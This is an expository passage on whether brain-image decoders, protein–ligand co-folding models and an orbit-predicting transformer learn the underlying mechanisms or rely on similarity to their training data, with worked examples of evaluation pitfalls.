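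To find out whether the translators captured more than this, they tested whether the features predicted from each test scan were closer to the true features of the test picture than to those of any of the 8,859 training pictures. With Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features, the test picture was the closest match almost 0% of the time. The test is hard because some training pictures closely resemble the test picture, but several of the VGG19 layers that iCNN uses did moderately well.

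Shirakawa and colleagues then removed one cluster at a time from the training set and checked which of the 40 clusters the predicted features most resembled. As a control, they trained on the same number of pictures without excluding the cluster. Holding a cluster out made the translator much worse at identifying it. The predictions tended to resemble other clusters instead, and often none matched the held-out one.

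The control is also evidence in the decoders' favour. The translator receives only the scan, so it could distinguish between clusters only if the scans carried information about what the person was seeing. The scans did carry this information, and the translator used it much as a classifier would, to choose among kinds of picture it had already learned.

### How a pairwise score can mislead

Papers on brain decoding usually report a pairwise score. For each test scan, the experimenter compares the decoder's output with the true picture and with another picture from the test set. The output counts as correct if it is more similar to the true picture, so guessing gives 50%. In the held-out-cluster test, this score often stayed above 50% even for clusters that the translator never identified.

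Suppose a test set has 40 clusters of equal size, and a decoder that was never trained on skiing predicts features typical of surfing whenever someone looks at a skier. Nine clusters, including surfing, are closer to this prediction than skiing is, and the other 30 are farther away. The decoder never identifies the skiing cluster, but its pairwise score is still about 76%. In 75% of the pairs, the other picture comes from one of the 30 more distant clusters, so the decoder chooses correctly. In another 2.5%, both pictures show skiing, and it chooses correctly half the time by chance.

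The score is also generous to a decoder that recognises the right category but no details. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for a test set with k equally common categories:

Accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q.

Here q is the probability of winning when the two pictures belong to different categories. When they belong to the same category, the decoder can only guess. If it always distinguishes the categories (q = 1), it scores 75% with two categories and almost 99% with 40. A decoder can therefore reach a pairwise score of almost 99% by recovering only a picture's category.

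Scoring a picture by the same features that the decoder used to make it can inflate the result further. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a 2024 study that Nishimoto co-authored on imagined pictures. The study's method adjusts an image until its features, including its CLIP features, match those predicted from the scan. When Shirakawa and colleagues ran it with the CLIP features alone, the pairwise score was about 75% when they measured similarity with CLIP, but close to chance when they compared pixels. The pictures also looked substantially different from the targets, though this test used only ten natural images.

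### Selecting the best of five pictures

Text-to-image generators start from random noise, so the same features can produce different pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to it. Choosing that picture requires the test image, which nobody would have when decoding an unknown picture.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much this selection could achieve without any information from the brain. They shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, separately from the other voxels, so each voxel kept its usual set of values but the scans no longer corresponded to pictures. They used the shuffled data first for only the features of the rough draft, then for the text features as well, so that nothing in the input came from the right scan. In both cases, they could still find convincing matches by generating five pictures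 and keeping the best.

A rough calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that noise makes the generator draw something from one of 40 equally common clusters at random. A single picture will belong to the right cluster 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five will do so

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%

of the time. With 1,000 test images, that would give about 120 matches, more than enough to fill a figure in a paper.

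Using noise as the input is a control similar to withholding the picture in visual question answering, except that the model still receives input in which each voxel's value looks normal. Shirakawa and colleagues showed selected examples and did not report how often the noise produced a good match. Their experiment shows that selection can make reconstructions from noise look successful, but it doesn't show that real scans added nothing. To measure what the scans add, researchers could apply the same selection to real and shuffled scans and compare the success rates.

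The selection affected the published pictures more than the scores. Takagi and Nishimoto averaged similarity over all five pictures in their numerical evaluation. In a later report, they showed three of the five chosen at random, a practice Shirakawa and colleagues describe as fairer. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected their pictures the way Takagi and Nishimoto first did.

The main figures in the 2024 study of imagined pictures showed results from only one participant. Using the published code, the 2025 reanalysis could not consistently produce pictures as good as those in the paper. *MIRAGE* (2026), a newer method for imagined pictures (unrelated to the study of medical questions with the same name), generates ten pictures and shows those with the highest scores. The paper states this and treats the competing methods in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the figure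 doesn't show what a typical result looks like.

### What the generator adds

A generator can also produce an inaccurate picture when the translator's output is perfect. To test for this, Shirakawa and colleagues skipped the brain scan and gave each generator the true features of the target picture. In this recovery check, any difference between the output and the target must come from the choice of features or from the generator. Both text-guided decoders produced pictures that showed the same kind of thing as the target but did not look much like it, while iCNN's output closely resembled the target.

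Shirakawa and colleagues then checked Brain-Diffuser's features separately. The features for the rough draft alone produced a picture very similar to the target, while the CLIP features produced very different ones. So even a perfect translation of brain activity into CLIP features would not recover the picture. CLIP features describe a picture's content well, but many different pictures fit them, and the generator fills in the rest from its prior. They suggest calling such output a visualisation of decoded meaning instead of a reconstruction.

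*BrainBits* measures how much of the scan such decoders need. It compresses the scan into a small set of numbers, chosen to keep the reconstructions as good as possible. A few dozen numbers, in place of about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas, were enough to guide the generators to seemingly accurate pictures. Most of the visible detail can therefore come from the generator. The decoders may still rely on the scan, since that many numbers can convey a good deal about a picture's subject and layout.

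A similar check can help rule out the generator as the source of a detail. Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, scanned people looking at figures that make them see lines or colours that are not there. When the researchers gave their generator the true features of the figures, the pictures contained no illusory lines or colours, even after they added noise to the features. If such lines appear in a picture made from a scan, they are therefore unlikely to come from the generator's prior.

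### Why predictions stay among the training targets

The failure on held-out clusters has a mathematical explanation, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. Both text-guided decoders use linear regression as their translator, usually in a form called ridge regression. Let each row of a matrix X hold the voxel values of one training scan, and let the same row of Y hold the features of the picture that the person was viewing. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

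W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. For a new scan x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

Everything to the right of Yᵀ multiplies out to a list of n numbers, m₁ to mₙ, one for each training picture. The prediction is therefore

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ,

where y₁ to yₙ are the features of the training pictures. The new scan changes only the numbers m. Whatever the person is looking at, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets and cannot leave the space that they span.

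Suppose that three features record whether a picture shows fur, wheels and an outdoor scene. The training set contains a dog in a park, (1, 0, 1), and a car on a street, (0, 1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two has the form (a, b, a + b), so all predictions lie in a plane. The new picture, a cat on an office chair, has the features (1, 1, 0), which lie outside that plane.

Now suppose that the brain data are perfect, with three voxels that copy the three features exactly. If the penalty is negligible, both training pictures get a weight of 1/3, and the prediction is

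1/3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1/3 × (0, 1, 1) = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

The voxel for outdoor scenes has a value of 0, yet the outdoor feature has the highest predicted value. No other weights would give a better prediction, because this one is the point in the plane closest to the target, at a squared distance of 4/3.

Ten thousand more pictures with the same features as the dog or the car would not change the plane, but one picture of a cat on a sofa, (1, 0, 0), would remove the limit. With weights of −1 for the dog, 1 for the car and 2 for the cat, the prediction is exactly (1, 1, 0), even though no training picture shows both fur and wheels.

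In real datasets, the small number of training pictures also contributes to the problem. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that the features of n training pictures span at most n dimensions. Deeprecon has 1,200 training pictures, while the VGG19 features have about a million dimensions, although many of these are redundant. The best possible prediction is the point in the span closest to the true features, as in the example. Researchers can calculate it from the pictures before they scan anyone.

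Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's translator with one that, like ridge regression, uses the same voxels for every feature. They then compared its squared error with that of the best possible prediction. The unavoidable part, which cleaner scans could not have reduced, made up 70% of the error for natural images and 40% for artificial shapes. The proof covers only linear translators and some closely related ones, but Shirakawa and colleagues argue that flexible neural networks can have the same problem.

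### How decoders can handle new pictures

The training set doesn't have to contain something similar to every possible picture. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues trained a ridge regression on 500,000 artificial examples and varied only the number of clusters the examples came from. With few clusters, the model never identified a cluster that was absent from training, but with enough of them it identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, because the clusters only had to span the feature space, not fill it. The simulations assumed a linear relation between features and brain activity and used a very large training set, so they show what varied training data can achieve under favourable conditions.

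Kamitani and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment that came close to those conditions. Miyawaki and his co-workers showed people random patterns on a 10 by 10 grid of squares, each of which could take one of two values, so 2¹⁰⁰ patterns were possible. After training on only 440 of them, the decoder could reconstruct letters and geometric shapes that were not in its training data. It predicted small patches of the image separately and then combined them. This works because neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the brain's early visual areas, a documented mechanism that the decoder could use for any pattern.

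The older method in the comparison, iCNN, also generalised beyond its training pictures. Shen and colleagues trained it only on natural images, then tested it on letters and artificial shapes. When people judged which of two candidates a reconstruction resembled, they chose correctly 99.6% of the time for letters and 91.0% for shapes. When the choice was based on pixel correlation, the figures were 95.6% and 70.5%. These are also pairwise scores, so they are weak evidence about fine detail. But recognising a familiar category cannot explain them, since the training set contained no letters or shapes of this kind.

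The derivation above assumes that all features share the same voxels, so every feature gets the same weights m. iCNN's translator instead selects separate voxels for each feature, so the weights can differ between features and the prediction can fall outside the span of the training targets.

However, this explains only part of iCNN's advantage. On real scans, Otsuka and colleagues found that selecting voxels reduced the prediction error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. They attribute the small gain to noisy scans and to features that depend on many voxels at once. They also attribute iCNN's sharper pictures to improvements in its generator.

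### Holding out whole categories in newer decoders

In November 2026, Kim, Park and colleagues published a stricter held-out-group test in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They used Brain-Diffuser and two newer decoders, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, with four participants from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each time, they removed from one participant's training data every picture that contained any member of a broad category, such as animals. Shirakawa and colleagues' test was less strict because they held out clusters, and a picture from another cluster could still show the held-out thing in the background.

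Besides a pairwise score based on CLIP, Kim and colleagues used object detectors to check whether the reconstruction contained the right object. If the person had seen a zebra, the picture had to contain a zebra. The table gives averages over 12 categories:

| Decoder | Pairwise score, category in training | Pairwise score, category held out | Right object, category in training | Right object, category held out |
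|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

When a category was held out of training, Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost more than three-quarters of their ability to show the right object, though their pairwise scores stayed above 80%. Removing the same number of pictures that did not contain that category made almost no difference, so the loss did not come from having less data. Brain-IT kept about 63% of its ability, a clear improvement. Both MindEye2 and Brain-IT had also trained on scans of other people looking at the held-out category, but this helped MindEye2 little, so those scans alone do not explain Brain-IT's result.

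Kim and colleagues then reduced the loss by learning the forward process. They trained a network, called an encoder, to predict a person's brain activity from a picture, using none of that person's responses to the held-out category. They used the encoder to predict responses to the missing pictures and added these synthetic scans to the decoder's training data. On real scans, the share of reconstructions with the right object rose to 27.3% for Brain-Diffuser, 28.8% for MindEye2 and 38.6% for Brain-IT.

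The encoder was trained on other people's responses to the category, so it might have passed on information from those responses. But synthetic scans from an encoder trained without anyone's responses to the category still closed 41% of the gap between a decoder trained without the category and one trained on real scans of it. In a further check with one participant, synthetic scans for pictures outside the category closed only 2% of the gap, compared with 64% for correctly matched scans of the category.

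Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to whether a network receives picture features or has to produce them. The encoder starts from the features of an image network that already represents zebras well, so it only has to learn how such features relate to voxels. The decoder has to produce zebra features from a scan, but its training data included no scans paired with those features. For a linear translator like Brain-Diffuser's, the synthetic scans add the missing pictures to the weighted sum. The test scans were real, so the improvement also shows that brain activity contains information about unfamiliar categories that the decoders had not used.

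## Predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. To improve such a molecule, called a ligand, chemists need to know where its atoms sit on the protein. This position, the ligand's pose, is the hidden target. Chemists understand what holds a ligand in place far better than anyone yet understands how a picture gives rise to brain activity, so they can identify the part of the input that encodes the mechanism and destroy it.

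In the documented physical mechanism, a ligand settles where its shape and charges suit the protein's, because opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form between suitable atoms, and no two atoms can occupy the same space. But related proteins often bind similar ligands in similar places, so a model could also find the right pose by matching a new protein and ligand to a similar pair in its training data.

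### Co-folding models and the 2 Å criterion

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a compact shape. Residues have different side chains, which can be large or small, charged or neutral. Ligands usually bind in a pocket, where they touch the side chains of perhaps a dozen residues. Docking programs, the older way to predict a pose, start from a known protein structure, try the ligand in many positions and estimate the energy of each.

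Co-folding models start from less information, the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, and predict the positions of all the atoms together. The best known is AlphaFold 3, and others include Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Most also use a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up matching positions in the sequences of related proteins. As *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains, the alignment helps a model identify the regions that evolution has preserved.

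To score a pose, researchers lay the predicted protein over the experimental one and measure how far each of the ligand's N atoms is from its true position. They combine these distances, d₁ to d_N, into a root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √((d₁² + … + d_N²) / N).

A prediction usually counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are about 1.5 Å apart. A prediction can pass even if part of the ligand is in the wrong place. For example, if 25 atoms of a 30-atom ligand are each off by 0.5 Å, and a side group of 5 atoms points the wrong way so that each is off by 4 Å, the RMSD is 1.7 Å.

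By this standard, AlphaFold 3 did very well on PoseBusters, a common benchmark. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a success rate of about 81%, compared with 38% for the best earlier learned method. When given the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, while the docking program AutoDock Vina reached about 60%.

### Disrupting the binding site

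Masters and colleagues wanted to know whether such poses depend on the contacts between ligand and protein. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail of three phosphate groups, and positively charged side chains in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers found the 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced them all, in three different ways:

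- With glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. This removes the contacts and leaves the pocket empty.
- With phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring. This removes the contacts and fills the pocket.
- With a dissimilar residue. The researchers measured dissimilarity as √((Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²), where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Positively charged lysine became glycine, for example, and small alanine became bulky tryptophan.

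They also simulated how the atoms move under physical forces to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound. The table compares the simulations with the predictions of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

| Binding site of CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | Close to the true pose in all four models |
| All glycine | 0.42 | Same binding mode in all four, with small shifts |
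| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP entirely in the pocket in two models, still drawn towards it in the others |
| All dissimilar | 0.00 | ATP in the original pocket, in much the same pose |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the mutations don't change, and nothing blocks its way into the empty pocket. In the simulation, ATP would still bind part of the time, so predicting that it stays there is not clearly a mistake. The other two changes make binding impossible in the simulation. Several predictions for these sites had overlapping protein and ligand atoms, which no real structure could have. The models did respond a little to the new residues. With the dissimilar residues, for instance, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked ATP's ring system against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a favourable contact.

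CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models might have memorised that complex. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, which none of the models had trained on. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even with the site intact, so its results are of little use here. The other three models placed the inhibitor correctly and kept it near the same pose through all three changes. However, MEK1 was still somewhat familiar because it is a kinase, like CDK2. Kinases are a large family with similar ATP pockets, and the archive holds many with inhibitors in that pocket.

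In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked for a much broader test than the two case studies. Masters and colleagues responded by mutating the binding sites of all 285 complexes in CASF-2016, a standard test set, and running AlphaFold 3 on them. With every type of mutation they tried, more than half of the poses that AlphaFold 3 had predicted correctly stayed within 2 Å of the original. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42 to 52% had the native pose after mutation, compared with 78% when the site was intact.

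AlphaFold 3 therefore uses the residues in the pocket, since disrupting them lowered its score by 26 to 36 percentage points. But a model that relied mainly on those contacts should have lost far more, at least when phenylalanine filled the pocket. Masters and colleagues found no property of the protein or ligand that predicted which poses would stay in place. In particular, the number of related examples in the training data made no difference, although it should have if each pose that stayed in place were memorized from one often-repeated complex.

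### Why a pose can survive the loss of its site

The alignment may be part of the explanation. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for related proteins will probably return the same sequences after the mutations as before. These relatives still have a working site, so the input still contains the information that the mechanism-removal test was meant to remove. AlphaFold 3 is also insensitive to mutations elsewhere in a protein. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) found that, on average, up to 40% of a protein's residues could change before the predicted fold differed meaningfully.

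The obvious control would be to leave out the alignment, but AlphaFold 3 may not work without it. Obendorf, Doering and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* that it misfolded whole proteins when they withheld both the alignment and the template structures it can also use. Chai-1 and Boltz-2, a newer version of Boltz-1, still produced generally correct folds, so they would be better suited to repeating the mutation tests without an alignment.

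Another reviewer objected that co-folding models are built for pairs that are known to bind. They always output a pose and cannot indicate that the ligand doesn't bind. Their training data contain few examples of failed binding, because the Protein Data Bank mostly records successes. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* (2026) describes the resulting shortage of data on molecules that look as if they should bind but don't. If binding is assumed, the usual pocket is a sensible prior for where to put the ligand. And when a ligand doesn't bind, there is no true pose to compare the prediction with. The objection doesn't apply to overlapping atoms, though, which are wrong whether or not the ligand binds.

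The reviewers also noticed that confidence had dropped below 90 for the altered versions of the first case studies, and one argued that only predictions above 90 should be discussed. The results on 285 complexes partly address this objection, because the share of poses that stayed in place hardly depended on confidence, although the published figures use a threshold of 80.

Failing this test does not by itself show that a method lacks physics. In their reply to the reviewers, Masters and colleagues describe removing ATP from the predicted CDK2 structures and putting it back with a docking program, Smina. Smina's pose was 2.7 Å from the reference for the unchanged site and 2.3 Å for the site packed with phenylalanine. A quick energy calculation also rated the packed site as the better binder. The predicted structures may have biased Smina's result, since the co-folding model had already arranged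 the side chains around ATP. Of the physics-based methods here, only the computationally demanding simulation clearly detected the blocked pocket.

### Changing the ligand instead

Altering the ligand avoids the alignment problem because the protein stays the same. Masters and colleagues took glucose bound to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase and added methyl groups, one at a time, to the oxygen atoms that form its hydrogen bonds. Each addition removes a hydrogen bond and makes the molecule bulkier. In simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 for ordinary glucose to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three.

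AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the ligand gradually out of the pocket as methyl groups were added, but kept it nearby. This is roughly the physically correct response. Boltz-1 moved the ligand most slowly and placed even the fully altered version close to the original site. Chai-1 placed the ligand outside the pocket after the first methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, but their own simulation suggests that glucose with one methyl group still binds most of the time, so Chai-1 may have moved it too early.

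They then returned to ATP in CDK2 and replaced its negative tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. None of the altered molecules stayed bound in simulation. One positive group had little effect on any model's prediction. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the ligand out of the site but left its ring system in place, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. Chai-1 was the most sensitive model to lost hydrogen bonds but one of the least sensitive to charge, so a model's response to one physical change is a poor guide to its response to another.

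### Near-copies in the training data

The mutation tests show that a predicted pose can persist without its physical support, but they don't measure how often this matters for real proteins. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) approached that question by examining the role of training data in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix.

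A later release date does not make a structure new. Laboratories often publish a protein again with a slightly different ligand, and the result can be a near-copy of something in the training set. To find such cases, Škrinjar and colleagues compared each test complex with the training complexes on two measures. Pocket coverage is the percentage of residues around the test ligand that line up with residues around the training ligand. The SuCOS score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the two ligands, in their bound poses, overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. The similarity is the product:

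similarity = SuCOS × pocket coverage.

If the ligands overlap by 0.6 and the pockets by 90%, the similarity is 54. If only 30% of the pocket aligns, the similarity cannot exceed 30, however alike the ligands are. A high similarity therefore requires a similar pose in a similar pocket, which is what a model would need to copy the answer.

Developers had used looser filters. The validation of AlphaFold 3 treated a protein as new if it shared less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein. But two proteins of 300 residues can differ at 200 positions and still have the same fold and nearly the same pocket. The validation also compared ligands by their chemical fragments, with a threshold of 85% similarity. Two ligands with different side groups can fall below that threshold even though their common core sits in the pocket the same way. In either case, the test example would count as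 new, although a model could copy most of the pose from a similar training example.

For all four models, success fell as similarity to the training data fell. To judge success, Škrinjar and colleagues required an RMSD below 2 Å and also checked the distances between ligand and protein atoms, but the trend was the same with RMSD alone. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of the 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, and three other models on 16 to 28%. On the whole benchmark, *Pearl* (2025) reports 74% for AlphaFold 3, though this figure is somewhat generous because it takes the best of five predictions.

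The overall score depends heavily on how many near-copies a benchmark contains. In Runs N' Poses, 75% of the ligands have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters. A model that is right on 85% of cases above 50 and 25% of cases below would score 70% on the first benchmark and 77% on the second, even though its accuracy on each kind of case is the same.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by giving a docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of the pocket. The program did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases was not unusually difficult. But *Measuring Interpolation and Redundancy in Affinity Generalization* (2026) found that Smina succeeded on 62% of 50 proteins from novel families and 86% of 50 from well-represented ones. Smina cannot copy poses from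 a training set, so some of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar proteins must have another cause. Boltz-2 had a similar gap, 46% against 66%, when given an alignment. Without one, its success rate fell to 2% on the novel families and stayed at 66% on the familiar ones.

Škrinjar and colleagues also measured how well copying alone would perform. They took the most similar training complex, used it as a template to model the test protein, and fitted the new ligand over the old one. On complexes with high similarity, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3 by the RMSD criterion. The method has an unfair advantage because choosing the most similar complex requires knowing the true pose, but it shows that the training data contained an accurate answer. In one example, all four models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the correct one. The mistake may have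 come from a similar group in the nearest training complex.

The models had more trouble with unfamiliar ligand poses in otherwise familiar pockets than with finding the pocket. Even at similarities between 30 and 40, the closest training protein shared more than 60% of its sequence with the test protein on average, and the models usually got the protein's shape around the ligand right. They did better with ligands such as cofactors, which appear in the archive in many different proteins and account for most of the successes at low similarity. Variety seems to help here much as it did for the brain decoders. More data of the usual kind helped less. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 additional entries, which made more of the test complexes near-copies of training examples but brought no visible improvement on the rest.

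Making poses more physically plausible did not change the trend either. About 23% of the predictions from the four models placed ligand and protein atoms too close together. Boltz-1x, a variant that adds simple physical forces while it generates a structure, fixes most of these errors, but a ligand that doesn't overlap the protein can still be in the wrong place. Its success rate was no higher than Boltz-1's and depended on similarity in the same way.

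Newer models do better on the difficult cases. The drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs reports that its system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. The steep decline is therefore specific to the earlier models and not a limit of co-folding itself.

### Hundreds of unpublished structures of one protein

A test on unpublished structures produced more favourable results. While developing drugs against Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) determined the structures of 551 ligands bound to it. They kept these structures private, so no model could have trained on them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* uses the 489 that were clear enough to judge a pose.

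AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a physics-based docking program, placed 40%. It used a single fixed structure of the protein, taken from a complex with another inhibitor, so a more flexible docking method might have done better. But people commonly use docking this way, and the co-folding models received only the sequence.

Kim and colleagues then looked for signs of copying. For each ligand, they found the most similar one that was public before the training cutoff, measuring similarity by shared chemical fragments and by the largest shared piece of the molecule. Neither measure was meaningfully related to AlphaFold 3's error. The model placed some ligands within 1 Å of the true pose even though they had little resemblance to any earlier ligand.

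The models did much worse at predicting changes in the protein's shape. Some ligands twist Mac1's backbone at one point or open a loop by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in 4 of the 19 structures that had it and in 8 that lacked it. It predicted the open loop in none of the 20 structures that had it. These changes are rare in the collection, so missing them barely lowers the overall score. Packing between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may have contributed to some of the changes. More surprisingly, the predicted ligand was often in the right place even when the pocket around it had the wrong shape, which should seldom happen if a method works out the pose from the fit between the two.

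Obendorf and colleagues saw the same separation in other proteins. In LRRK2, a kinase, all the models that folded the protein correctly placed an inhibitor to within 1.3 Å. But most of them missed the unusual orientation of a nearby residue, which no earlier structure in the archive had shown.

### What the models may have learned

Kim and colleagues found no effect of similarity and Škrinjar and colleagues found a strong one, but the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands' chemistry, and all their ligands bind in one site of one protein. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were already in public databases before the models' cutoffs. The pocket was therefore familiar in every case, and a ligand with new chemistry could still bind there in a familiar pose. Many of the 489 might count as near-copies by the measure that multiplies pose overlap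 by pocket coverage. Nobody has published that calculation, which would allow a direct comparison of the two results.

The ligands also varied little. Most belonged to four groups with shared cores, and few closely resembled an earlier ligand in their chemical fragments, which makes any relation between similarity and accuracy harder to detect. However, Boltz-2 did worse than AlphaFold 3, even though it had a later training cutoff and could have trained on more Mac1 structures. This result would be unexpected if the models were simply recalling earlier Mac1 complexes.

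The models may have learned where the parts of a ligand tend to go in each familiar kind of pocket, and they may recognise the pocket largely from the protein's overall sequence and its relatives. This would fit most of these findings. The models could place new ligands in Mac1 by matching the ligands' chemical groups to known positions, but they would have trouble with poses unlike any in the archive, and replacing a dozen residues would often leave their predictions unchanged. This is more than copying a stored complex, but it does not involve working out the forces in the particular pocket. The partial responses to methyl groups and charge suggest that some models also learned physical regularities.

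If the models mostly learned where ligands go when they bind, they should be poor at recognising molecules that don't bind. Kim and colleagues tested this on three other proteins. In earlier projects, researchers had used docking to choose promising molecules for these proteins, then measured whether they bound. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the molecules that bound from those that didn't.

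| Protein | Molecules tested | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.605 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 0.464 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was nearly useless for two of the three proteins. Kim and colleagues caution that docking had an advantage because it had been used to select the molecules. Boltz-2 did better than AlphaFold 3 with a separate component that predicts how strongly a molecule binds. That component was trained on about 1.2 million binding measurements, which provide information that an archive of successful complexes lacks. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* (2026) reports a related weakness. AlphaFold 3 often favoured ligands for the wrong kinase if that kinase had a cysteine residue in a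 similar position.

One objection to the mutation tests is that no natural protein has a pocket lined with eleven phenylalanines, so the models' training data contained nothing like it. Real ligands that bind outside the usual pocket avoid this problem because their correct binding site is known. Obendorf and colleagues tested one, the cancer drug candidate zovegalisib, which binds to the protein PI3Kα in a hidden pocket near the ATP site. Every model put it in the ATP site, about 16 Å away. Physically blocking that site in the input did not help, and neither did directing Boltz-2 towards the correct pocket.

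Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, found the same error beyond that single complex. They ran Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of GPCRs, receptors in the cell membrane that many drugs target, from families absent from its training data. Its top-ranked prediction was within 2.5 Å for 37% of the ligands, and at least one of its top five predictions was within that distance for 45%. It often placed ligands in the main pocket when they belong elsewhere on the receptor. Like Kim and colleagues, they saw no clear trend with protein or ligand similarity, but they too measured the two separately.

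In 84 of the failures, Boltz-1x found roughly the right pocket but not the right pose. For 45 of these, physics-based docking into the predicted protein produced a correct pose among its top five. The predicted protein was therefore accurate enough in those cases for docking to find a pose that Boltz-1x had missed, although a user without the experimental structure would still have to pick it from the five. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

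## Predicting planetary orbits with and without Newton's law

A planet orbiting a star is a much simpler case than a protein binding a ligand. Nobody can calculate exactly how strongly a protein holds a ligand, or list everything that a co-folding model learned from its archive, but one short law determines the planet's path. Experimenters can also simulate as many systems as they like, so file formats, hospitals and the wording of questions can't reveal the answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts such orbits almost perfectly has learned the law of gravity, and found little evidence that it has.

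### A very good forecaster

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the others. Coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the bin numbers. It had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position in each sequence, as a language model predicts the next word.

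The transformer could forecast orbits. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because a planet doesn't move far between two observations. Repeating the last position gives a squared error about 650 times smaller than always predicting the orbit's average position, or an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's error was another 6,000 times smaller than that. When it had to predict 100 steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

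To make these forecasts with Newton's laws, a model would need the system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The input contains only positions, so the model is meant to infer the rest of the state from past positions and then apply the laws. Training scored only the next position, not the state itself.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit the same few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its preference for some of those rules over others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer rules that depend on the Newtonian state. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read a network's internal activity.

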